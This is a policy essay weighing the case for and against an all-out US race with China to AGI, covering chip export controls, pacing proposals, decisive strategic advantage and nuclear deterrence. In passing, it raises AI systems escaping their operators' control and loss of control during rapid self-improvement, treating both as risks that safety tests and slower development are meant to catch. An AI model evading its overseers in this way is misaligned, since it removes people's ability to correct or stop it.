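# Racing China to Advanced AI: The Arguments For and Against an All-Out American Strategy

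## The two countries, the models and the policy of beating China

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and American politicians commonly describe their rivalry as a race. Many US officials and company leaders believe the country must build the most advanced AI before China does. Some would put that goal ahead of almost every other, including limits meant to keep AI safe. Critics reply that such a race would endanger whoever won it. Both sides cite a few technical facts about what it takes to build these systems and how easily a rival can copy them.

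### Models, weights and chips

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them in the United States; their best-known Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. In his April testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) put China's top models several months or more behind the American ones.

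A developer trains a model by feeding it huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips such as those the American company Nvidia designs. Running the finished model for millions of users takes more still. Planned spending gives a rough idea of who can get that compute. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, while Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion across three years.

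A model's weights are computer files, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most top American developers keep their models closed, storing the weights on servers they control and selling access. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download, run and modify the weights. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, which is one reason Americans argued over open weights in 2026.

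A competitor can also learn from a closed model without obtaining its weights. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Chan told the committee that the campaigns were serious, but that distillation improves a model only so far and that Chinese researchers have made innovations of their own.

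Export controls are government limits on selling or giving access to listed goods or technology abroad. The controls discussed here cover AI chips and the machines that make them, most importantly the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML, which print the finest circuits. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy those machines, so they use older equipment and pass each wafer through it several times, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

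The race might be for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or for superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks.

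The word has also had an official use since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new name to the technologies covered by the existing legal definition of AI, at least until Congress or the president adopts another definition. A federal document about Super Intelligence may therefore be about ordinary software. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor, objected in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* that the term already has a very specific meaning in the tech world.

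### How winning became the policy

China's government adopted its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. Chan describes the plan and a more recent initiative, "AI Plus", as an effort to work AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services. American measures at first concerned chips. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. The Biden administration went further in October 2022 and again in 2023, restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

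None of this committed the United States to building AGI. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. (The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs.) A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. They said the dominant view in American politics was still that the country should preserve a general technological advantage over China.

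In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers, and let anyone download it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites R1 as an example of a model that organisations can run and adapt themselves, a flexibility that has led some American businesses to experiment with Chinese models. The release was also awkward for Washington because the US government had already restricted China's access to chips twice.

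The second Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The summary on the administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and lists three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It argues for winning on grounds of markets and influence, saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits. The summary does not mention AGI.

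On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he meant to keep it ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also dismissed the companies' concerns as "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the nation needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

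His later actions are more mixed than those remarks. At the end of September he signed what he called a morally binding accord with AI companies. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee that is to meet by 31 January 2027. In early October, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), he created a body under the Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) describes as one of a long series of similar refusals.

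### Racing, leading and pacing

People who talk about beating China may mean any of three policies, and the differences matter for almost every argument about the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the clearest definition of racing. A country races to AGI if it acts on frontier AI mainly to speed up its own development and so reach AGI before anyone else. The target could also be superintelligence, or any AI powerful enough to provide a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate all rivals. Unless there are overwhelming reasons not to, such a country should refuse any rules or voluntary limits that may slow its own frontier development, and should try to slow its rivals' development.

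A race, on this definition, needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the contest. A government may likewise want better AI than China's for its factories, hospitals and armed forces without racing, since a country that fell behind in such a contest could catch up later. Katzke and Futerman argue that pursuing this kind of general technological lead need not include a race to superintelligence. If AI progress has no finish line, a month's delay sets a country back about a month, but if the first to reach one can dominate everyone else, the same delay could let a rival do so, and almost any precaution that causes delay starts to look too risky. Racing's supporters therefore have to establish, among other premises, that such a finish line exists.

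Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is the best-known version. As Kumari reports it, he wants to give companies time to improve their safeguards and independent evaluators time to check them, without halting training or technical progress. He would start with evaluators working inside the companies, then move to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually seek a global arrangement. He also wants the United States and its allies to restrict chip sales, stop smuggling, close off remote access to data centres and protect model weights from theft. He expects these measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The lead matters to him partly because it limits how much American companies can slow down before Chinese projects could move ahead.

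Amodei shows how the label that fits a person can change. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counted him among the advocates of racing, citing his view that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. He still wants the United States to stay ahead, but he now argues openly for limits on his own side, which a racer's first priority rules out.

### An export control, a building permit and a waived test

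Concrete measures are a better guide than slogans, though some of them turn out to reveal very little.

People support controls on chip exports for different reasons. Advocates of racing China want to slow its progress. Chan sees the controls as one way to keep American models' performance edge, though he warns that they have also spurred China to build up its own chip industry. Amodei supports them because a larger lead leaves more room for caution. A similar agreement has appeared in Congress. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for slowing AI development, while the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against losing the country's edge. By November both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

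*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that three such measures have since won approval from the last committee chairman they needed, though the defence bill itself has yet to pass. One would let Congress block chip licences for China, another would require location tracking in advanced processors, and the third would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools. Concern behind the measures is bipartisan. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying on 3 December that "our national security was jeopardized", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

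The administration that talks most insistently about winning has also allowed chip sales to China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. A government committed to an all-out race would probably not have issued those licences. The main argument for the sales is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* treats this as the strongest argument left to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The argument concerns who leads the chip industry in the long run, and it makes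 most sense to someone who doesn't expect the race to be decided soon.

Support for faster data centre permits is only slightly better evidence of which policy someone favours. Chan recommends quicker permitting because electricity has become a bottleneck for American data centres, while China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. People who want to race and people who want a general lead would both support this. For someone who favours pacing, it depends on how the data centre is used. Pacing restrains frontier research but not the use of AI, and the same chips can serve hospitals or run safety evaluations. The permit works against pacing if the developer uses the new centre for a larger training run at full speed.

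Suppose a company is due to spend six weeks testing whether a new model can help people build weapons or can escape its operators' control, and the government waives the test because a Chinese company may be close behind. Pacing rules out the waiver, since the purpose of going slower is to allow time for such tests. A country that wants a general lead also has little reason to grant it, because a serious accident could harm its position more than a six-week delay would. The waiver makes sense as policy only if arriving first is worth nearly any risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that racing involves a willingness to trade some safety for competitive advantage.

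A waived test would not by itself show that the United States is racing China. Companies also skip tests to save money or to beat a domestic competitor, and a sensible racer would keep a test that catches faults early. In September Trump cited China as a reason not to slow down, which is close to a racer's reasoning. But in the same week David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI companies that he would support their decision to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were frightening enough. That offer would be odd if everything depended on how soon the country reached advanced AI. Because the definition of racing depends on motive, it would be useful to ask an official who waives a test whether he would have required it if China had been two years behind.

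## The case for racing, premise by premise

An official who waives a safety test because China is close behind is assuming that coming second would be worse than anything the test might have found. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the reasoning behind that assumption as four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI, or some comparably powerful AI, soon.
2. Whoever controls it while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
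3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to AGI already or probably will.

If these premises are true, one country will soon be able to dominate the others, and if the United States holds back, that country will probably be China. Racing looks like the obvious way to prevent this. The argument depends on every premise. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years has little reason to give up anything for speed today. If coming first brings no lasting dominance, the loser can catch up. A government has no reason to hurry if it would be equally safe whoever won, or if it has no competitor.

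Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which imply that losing would be terrible but not that racing is less dangerous than losing. Suppose racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points and adds 5 points to the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both countries. Racing then makes sense only if the catastrophe would be less than four times as bad as a Chinese victory, with both measured against an American victory, and people who accept all four premises could still disagree about that.

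Much of the opposition accepts the premises, at least at first, and argues that racing doesn't follow from them. Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, then argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous for whoever enters it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin by granting every premise, and only later question two of them. They doubt that AI slightly better than a rival's would be enough to dominate, and they doubt that China is racing. On the first point, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. On the second, Chan describes China's national plans as aimed mostly at using AI across the economy.

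These critics mostly don't dispute the timing, and recent progress has made it harder to attack. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), observes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He runs one of those companies, and writing code still falls short of matching the best humans at everything. But anyone who rejects the argument because they think AGI is far off now has to explain why this progress would stop.

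### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of the case for racing in 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on keeping superhuman AI under control until the company fired him that April, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares superintelligence to billions of automated scientists and engineers who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance. He is more tentative about China, predicting a rival effort without claiming that one already existed in 2024. He writes of what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, and recommends planning for an all-out Chinese effort.

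Aschenbrenner also tries to show that the conclusion follows from the premises. He accepts that developers may need to stop for, say, six months at a critical moment to make sure they can trust their systems. A country with a two-year lead could do that and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not. He calls an international safety treaty fanciful, because any government that took AGI seriously enough to sign would also see that a few months' delay could leave it permanently behind. The need for enough time to stop is probably the best reason a cautious person could have for going fast. But it only works if the leader does eventually stop, which a country that refuses every delay will never do.

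Sam Altman made a broader case in the Washington Post in July 2024. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes him as saying the choice was between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarians, with "no third option". He asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. Three months later Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits to every country that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off joining than competing.

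The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put it more bluntly in 2023, writing that the single greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). The congressional commission behind the Manhattan Project proposal went further than Altman by naming AGI itself as the goal of the race.

Officials tend to state the conclusion without the argument. On 15 September 2026, Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because of China and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Both remarks appear in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that relays Reuters' reporting. Trump said the same week that "whoever wins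 AI wins", which is closer to a claim about decisive advantage. It is hard to tell from these remarks whether the three men share Aschenbrenner's premises or only want American companies to stay in front.

Amodei has moved the furthest since 2024. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026, turns from AI's benefits to whether humanity is mature enough for such power. In May his company published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China but not for a race in the strict sense, since it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. In June he still presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. After proposing a slowdown in September, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what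 to do if China did not slow down too.

He and his company have barely changed their position on chips. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

Altman's change is harder to judge. Business Today's *AI for all* reports that in February 2026 he warned against concentrating advanced AI in a single company or nation. That broadly fits his earlier proposal for a coalition that would open up access to AI. His support in September for slowing down is harder to reconcile with that proposal, because a slowdown could count as the third option he had ruled out.

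### More reasons to hurry

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add three supporting arguments that people give for racing. One is that AGI would do a great deal of good, and sooner is better. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, and his dream scenario for the developing world is economic growth of 20 percent a year. If he is anywhere near right, delay would mean more deaths. But the benefits depend on developers being able to control the AI and on its owners using it well. A catastrophe could prevent a cure from ever arriving, which would be worse than getting it a year late.

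This argument also gives no reason to beat China, since a cancer drug discovered there would work for American patients too. It needs a further premise, such as Altman's claim, reproduced in OODA Loop (2024), that authoritarian governments would tightly control AI's medical and educational benefits to strengthen their own power. Pacing would also leave existing models in use, so a delay would forgo only what later models could add in that time.

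Another argument for racing is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend, needs advanced AI. Findings from weak systems may not hold for strong ones, so researchers need strong systems to study. They may also need them as assistants. OpenAI, for example, once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. On this view, slowing AI development would also slow safety research, so the world would gain little from waiting.

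Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing makes development twice as fast, each generation of AI is the best available for half as long, so researchers get half as much work out of it before something more capable replaces it. Researchers can still study the old model after that, but they have lost the months in which they could have learned from it before facing its successor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research consists of tests meant to show when a system has become too dangerous to develop or release. A developer that won't stop for fear of losing the race gets little from such a test.

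Some of the necessary precautions are laws and international agreements rather than research. Legislatures need time to debate and rival governments need time to negotiate, and better models would speed this up only slightly. Competition can also pull people and computing power away from safety. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its automated researcher in 2024, and reportedly never gave it the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. I think this example is awkward for defenders of racing, because their argument assumes that companies in a hurry will put their best systems to work on alignment.

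The remaining argument is that AI could speed up its own development. AI already helps to write the software behind new AI, and if that help becomes large enough, each generation will produce the next one faster. Suppose two projects follow the same path and stay six months apart. If progress speeds up tenfold, those six months will contain as much progress as five years do today, and the leader's advantage will grow from a slightly better model to a very different kind of machine. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be decisive. Anthropic makes a related argument that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips.

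This might not happen, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. The follower may also advance by stealing or copying the leader's work. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a rival with stolen weights could start its own rapid feedback loop and, if it were less careful, finish first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely, in which case neither government would hold the advantage. Of the three arguments, this one gives the strongest reason to worry about speed, but also the strongest reason for it, because it is the only one in which a short delay could be irreversible.

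### What an authoritarian government could do with the advantage

The premise that national security depends on who wins rests mostly on the fear that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Anthropic's *2028* explains that dictators have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they can go, and that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of police robots, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection, and an army that obeys one leader absolutely, so that neither a coup nor a popular revolt could succeed. He worries that such a dictatorship, unlike all past ones, might never end.

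The threat to other countries could begin well before that. Altman predicted in his article that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force foreign companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons. Anthropic offers a more specific example, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. This is a much smaller claim than world domination, and it is easier to believe because the model already exists.

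There is good evidence that the Party would use AI for repression at home, because it already does so. In Xinjiang, security agencies use facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data against ethnic minorities. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for controls that would hurt them, so it has an interest in describing the threat vividly. But others have extensively documented the surveillance in Xinjiang.

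How the Party would treat people it does not already rule is much less certain. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know its intentions and allows that it might leave other countries alone, but he would rather not depend on that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede the essential point, that a hostile state with a decisive strategic advantage would be a grave threat even if it never tried to rule the world. I think they are right, because a government can reasonably fear a state that is able to destroy it, even if that state's intentions are unknown.

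But Beijing can reason the same way. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. Katzke and Futerman point out that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that Americans always assume others will treat them as they would treat others. The newspaper has its own reasons to print that, but American planners still have to plan for a rival that believes it.

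### Would an American advantage be safer?

Many people would trust the United States more than China with advanced AI, for reasons beyond patriotism. Voters can remove an American government, and courts and newspapers can obstruct it. Aschenbrenner says he trusts democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and free societies are better at discovering and correcting their mistakes. He also expects a victorious America to offer China a deal, with a guarantee of non-interference, following the precedent of nuclear technology. The United States offered other countries help with its peaceful uses if they did not build bombs. Amodei's plan to share the benefits of AI is also based on the expectation that America would show restraint.

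A critic in the magazine Current Affairs finds this picture of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". He objects that Amodei describes the terrible power of these systems and then helps to supply them to the world's most lethal military, under a president who had just invaded a sovereign country. The case for trusting America depends on how its government behaves while it holds the advantage, and AI that removes a dictator's need for willing soldiers and police would do the same for an elected president. Katzke and Futerman think a successful superintelligence project would probably undermine American democracy from within.

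I still find it plausible that an American advantage would be less dangerous than a Chinese one. American institutions give more people the means to resist their government, even if AI would weaken those means. However, this comparison leaves out a world in which neither country dominates the other, so it supports racing less than advocates suppose. Altman rules that world out by asserting that there is "no third option". If such a world is achievable, advocates would have to show that American dominance is better than no dominance by either country, which is much harder than showing it is better than Chinese dominance.

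### The national interest and the moral claim

Advocates of racing often move between saying that it is good for the United States and saying that it is morally right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the two claims. The first requires only that racing make Americans better off, while the second requires that it make the world as a whole better off. That depends on an American victory being much better for everyone, including non-Americans.

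A Chinese official could make the same argument from national interest with the country names swapped, and it might be sound for both governments, but the moral versions of the argument would contradict each other. Someone in Kenya or Denmark has no particular reason to care about American advantage for its own sake, but would also suffer from any catastrophe that a race caused. An American could therefore believe that racing serves his country and still think it wrong to impose that risk on others.

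Critics usually attack the claim about national interest, because it is easier to defend than the moral claim. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy is against American security interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their arguments also count against the moral claim. This seems mostly right, since a race too dangerous for its likely winner is hard to recommend to everyone else. The one exception is that someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be about as bad as extinction might want Americans to accept a risk that was against their own interest, for the sake of everyone who would otherwise live under that tyranny.

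## Whether the first country to build superintelligence would dominate

Losing the AI race could mean permanent tyranny only if the winner could rule everyone else indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named that degree of power a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, he defined it as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination".

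People who talk about winning usually mean something much smaller than domination. A country with an economic lead is richer than its rivals but can't give them orders. A military edge makes a country more likely to win a war, but winning may not give it control. Mateusz, in a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed. Iraq is the weakest of these examples, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein. A monopoly on a weapon may also be temporary, and it is worth little in the long run if the country can't stop others from building the same weapon.

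Mateusz also considers how much harm domination would involve. The few inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, use stone-age tools and have violently resisted attempts at contact. An industrial power could kill them all, but it could not make them live by its values without doing more harm than most people would accept. Americans who want their values to prevail over China's without mass killing would need an extraordinary lead.

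### A sudden jump and an answer to nuclear weapons

Katzke and Futerman give two conditions under which superintelligence could provide such a lead. The first is a very rapid jump in military capability. If the gains came gradually, other states could start their own projects and stay roughly level. They would also see early who was going to win and have time to steal the work or interfere with it.

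The second condition is that the AI must defeat nuclear deterrence. A country that has lost every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities if some of its nuclear weapons survive, so its enemy has to stop short of conquering it. Both conditions are necessary. A superb new army would be of limited use against a China that could still destroy Los Angeles. And if a country got better at finding its rival's submarines only slowly, the rival would have time to hide them better.

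Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the first condition with numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 16 might not be able to dominate one at level 15, though a country at level 30 could. If that is right, reaching AGI first would matter less than getting far ahead and staying there, which is harder.

### From automated research to military dominance

The United States would have to go through several stages to get from advanced AI to dominance over China. In the first, AI systems would take over the work of AI researchers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this has arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. But adding automated researchers would speed up AI progress only if a shortage of researchers was holding it back. If the shortage is of chips to run experiments,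 even a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for them.

Aschenbrenner expects the improved systems to then build better ones. This feedback loop would widen a lead of months unless further improvements became too hard to find or too easy to copy.

Next the systems would work on physics, biology and weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed humans at most tasks. These experts know a lot about AI, but most of them probably have no experience bringing new weapons into service.

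Somebody would also have to build the weapons, a stage the political scientist James Fearon discusses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and then thousands of decisions by people and organisations with different goals. Advocates of racing therefore have to assume either that robots will remove most of the resulting delays or that the decisive weapon will be software.

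Software is the more convincing possibility. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a "wonder weapon" that could get past any cyber defence and disable an enemy's command systems. It also quotes a comparison of the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, although the conquistadors also had the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies. A software weapon would need no new factories, but it would have to work against nuclear forces whose owners had spent decades preparing for an attack.

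### Why nuclear forces are hard to disarm

Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would probably fail to give one country dominance over nuclear-armed rivals. He starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state devastate another country's population without first beating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make the Kim family give up its nuclear weapons. If America's wealth doesn't solve that problem today, an AI boom that multiplied that wealth might not either.

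According to Fearon, the stronger side usually won wars before nuclear weapons. In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side instead pressures the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country may prevail by accepting more risk if it cares more about the outcome. A Chinese government fighting for its survival would presumably accept a very high risk.

To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. If there are 100 targets and each attack independently has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per target it rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance that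 something survives to destroy a city. Nobody could test such an operation in advance, so Fearon doubts that an AI could even estimate its chance of success reliably.

The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys, isolating its command networks more thoroughly from outside systems, and choosing between plans by tossing a coin in private. If AI made the oceans transparent, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake. A perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or to smuggle small bombs into the country in advance, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

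One reply is that people can't list everything a superintelligence might do. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. Fearon calls this argument "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything physics permits, countries can't plan a defence against it, but racing to build it makes little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's generals or leaders, though he thinks this fanciful.

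Fearon's argument is weaker on timing. New submarines take years to build, so if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, China would have to rely on the forces it already had. The delays that slow an attacker's new weapons would also slow these countermeasures. Even so, the attacker has to succeed almost everywhere, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. This favours Fearon's conclusion for any AI whose powers we can roughly describe.

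A lead could still matter a great deal in smaller conflicts. Fearon notes that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh in much the same way. Either country would have good reason to want such an advantage, but it would not let one govern the other.

### Paperwork, theft and electricity

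Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that armed forces are too slow to turn a short lead in AI into power. Clearing a model for classified American military use can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. A government that believed it was about to win control of the world would surely speed up approval, so these delays are weaker evidence for his argument than the time it takes to build weapons.

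A rival might also catch up by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. If China can copy an American model, it doesn't have to repeat the work that produced it. But it would need enough chips to run the model, and if AI were improving itself very fast, a model stolen in March might be badly out of date by June. Theft therefore threatens a slow, steady lead more than one gained through the sudden jump that Katzke and Futerman describe.

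Graylin adds that any advantage based on software is temporary. For example, he says OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon matched the cyber skill of Anthropic's Mythos on new benchmarks. This shows how quickly one American company can catch another, but it doesn't show that a Chinese company could do the same with fewer chips.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing the best AI is what matters most. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on changes in other technologies to pay off. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that in past industrial revolutions the country that came out ahead was the one that spread such a technology through its whole economy. In the late twentieth century Japan kept up with the United States in the industries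 that produced information technology. It fell far behind in the industries that used it, and its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding made the case again in a December 2025 podcast, Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?*

Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power*. The electric dynamo dates from 1871, but electricity took decades to spread through the military, in searchlights, radios, submarines and gun controls. Factories had gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and made large gains after rebuilding their power systems so that each machine had its own motor. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but being first in this one application didn't help it much because it had too little electrical industry to exploit electricity fully. Until 1930, it produced less electricity per person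 than Britain had in 1910.

Ding and Dafoe argue that a country with a strong industrial base in a technology can keep its military advantage by adopting one application after another, though people sometimes read their work as showing that laggards always catch up. Their history gives the United States a reason to care about leading in AI over several decades, but not much reason to panic about a difference of a few months.

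The comparison with electricity may not hold for superintelligence. New technologies spread slowly partly because countries have to train engineers to use them. A superintelligence could do that engineering itself, including redesigning the factories that used it, which electricity could not do. Ding's history is probably a good guide to today's AI, but for much more capable systems it mainly shows that the remaining delays would come from construction, politics and people's unwillingness to change how they work.

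### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States once had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, from the summer of 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one of its own. The bomb helped end the war with Japan. It may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though it is hard to know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not get the Red Army out of Eastern Europe. In 1946 Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1948, still without a bomb, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States also could not keep its monopoly, because Soviet spies had obtained key information from the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima had shown that such a weapon worked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt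 and Alexandr Wang, describes how the pursuit of a monopoly eventually gave way to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could attack without being ruined itself.

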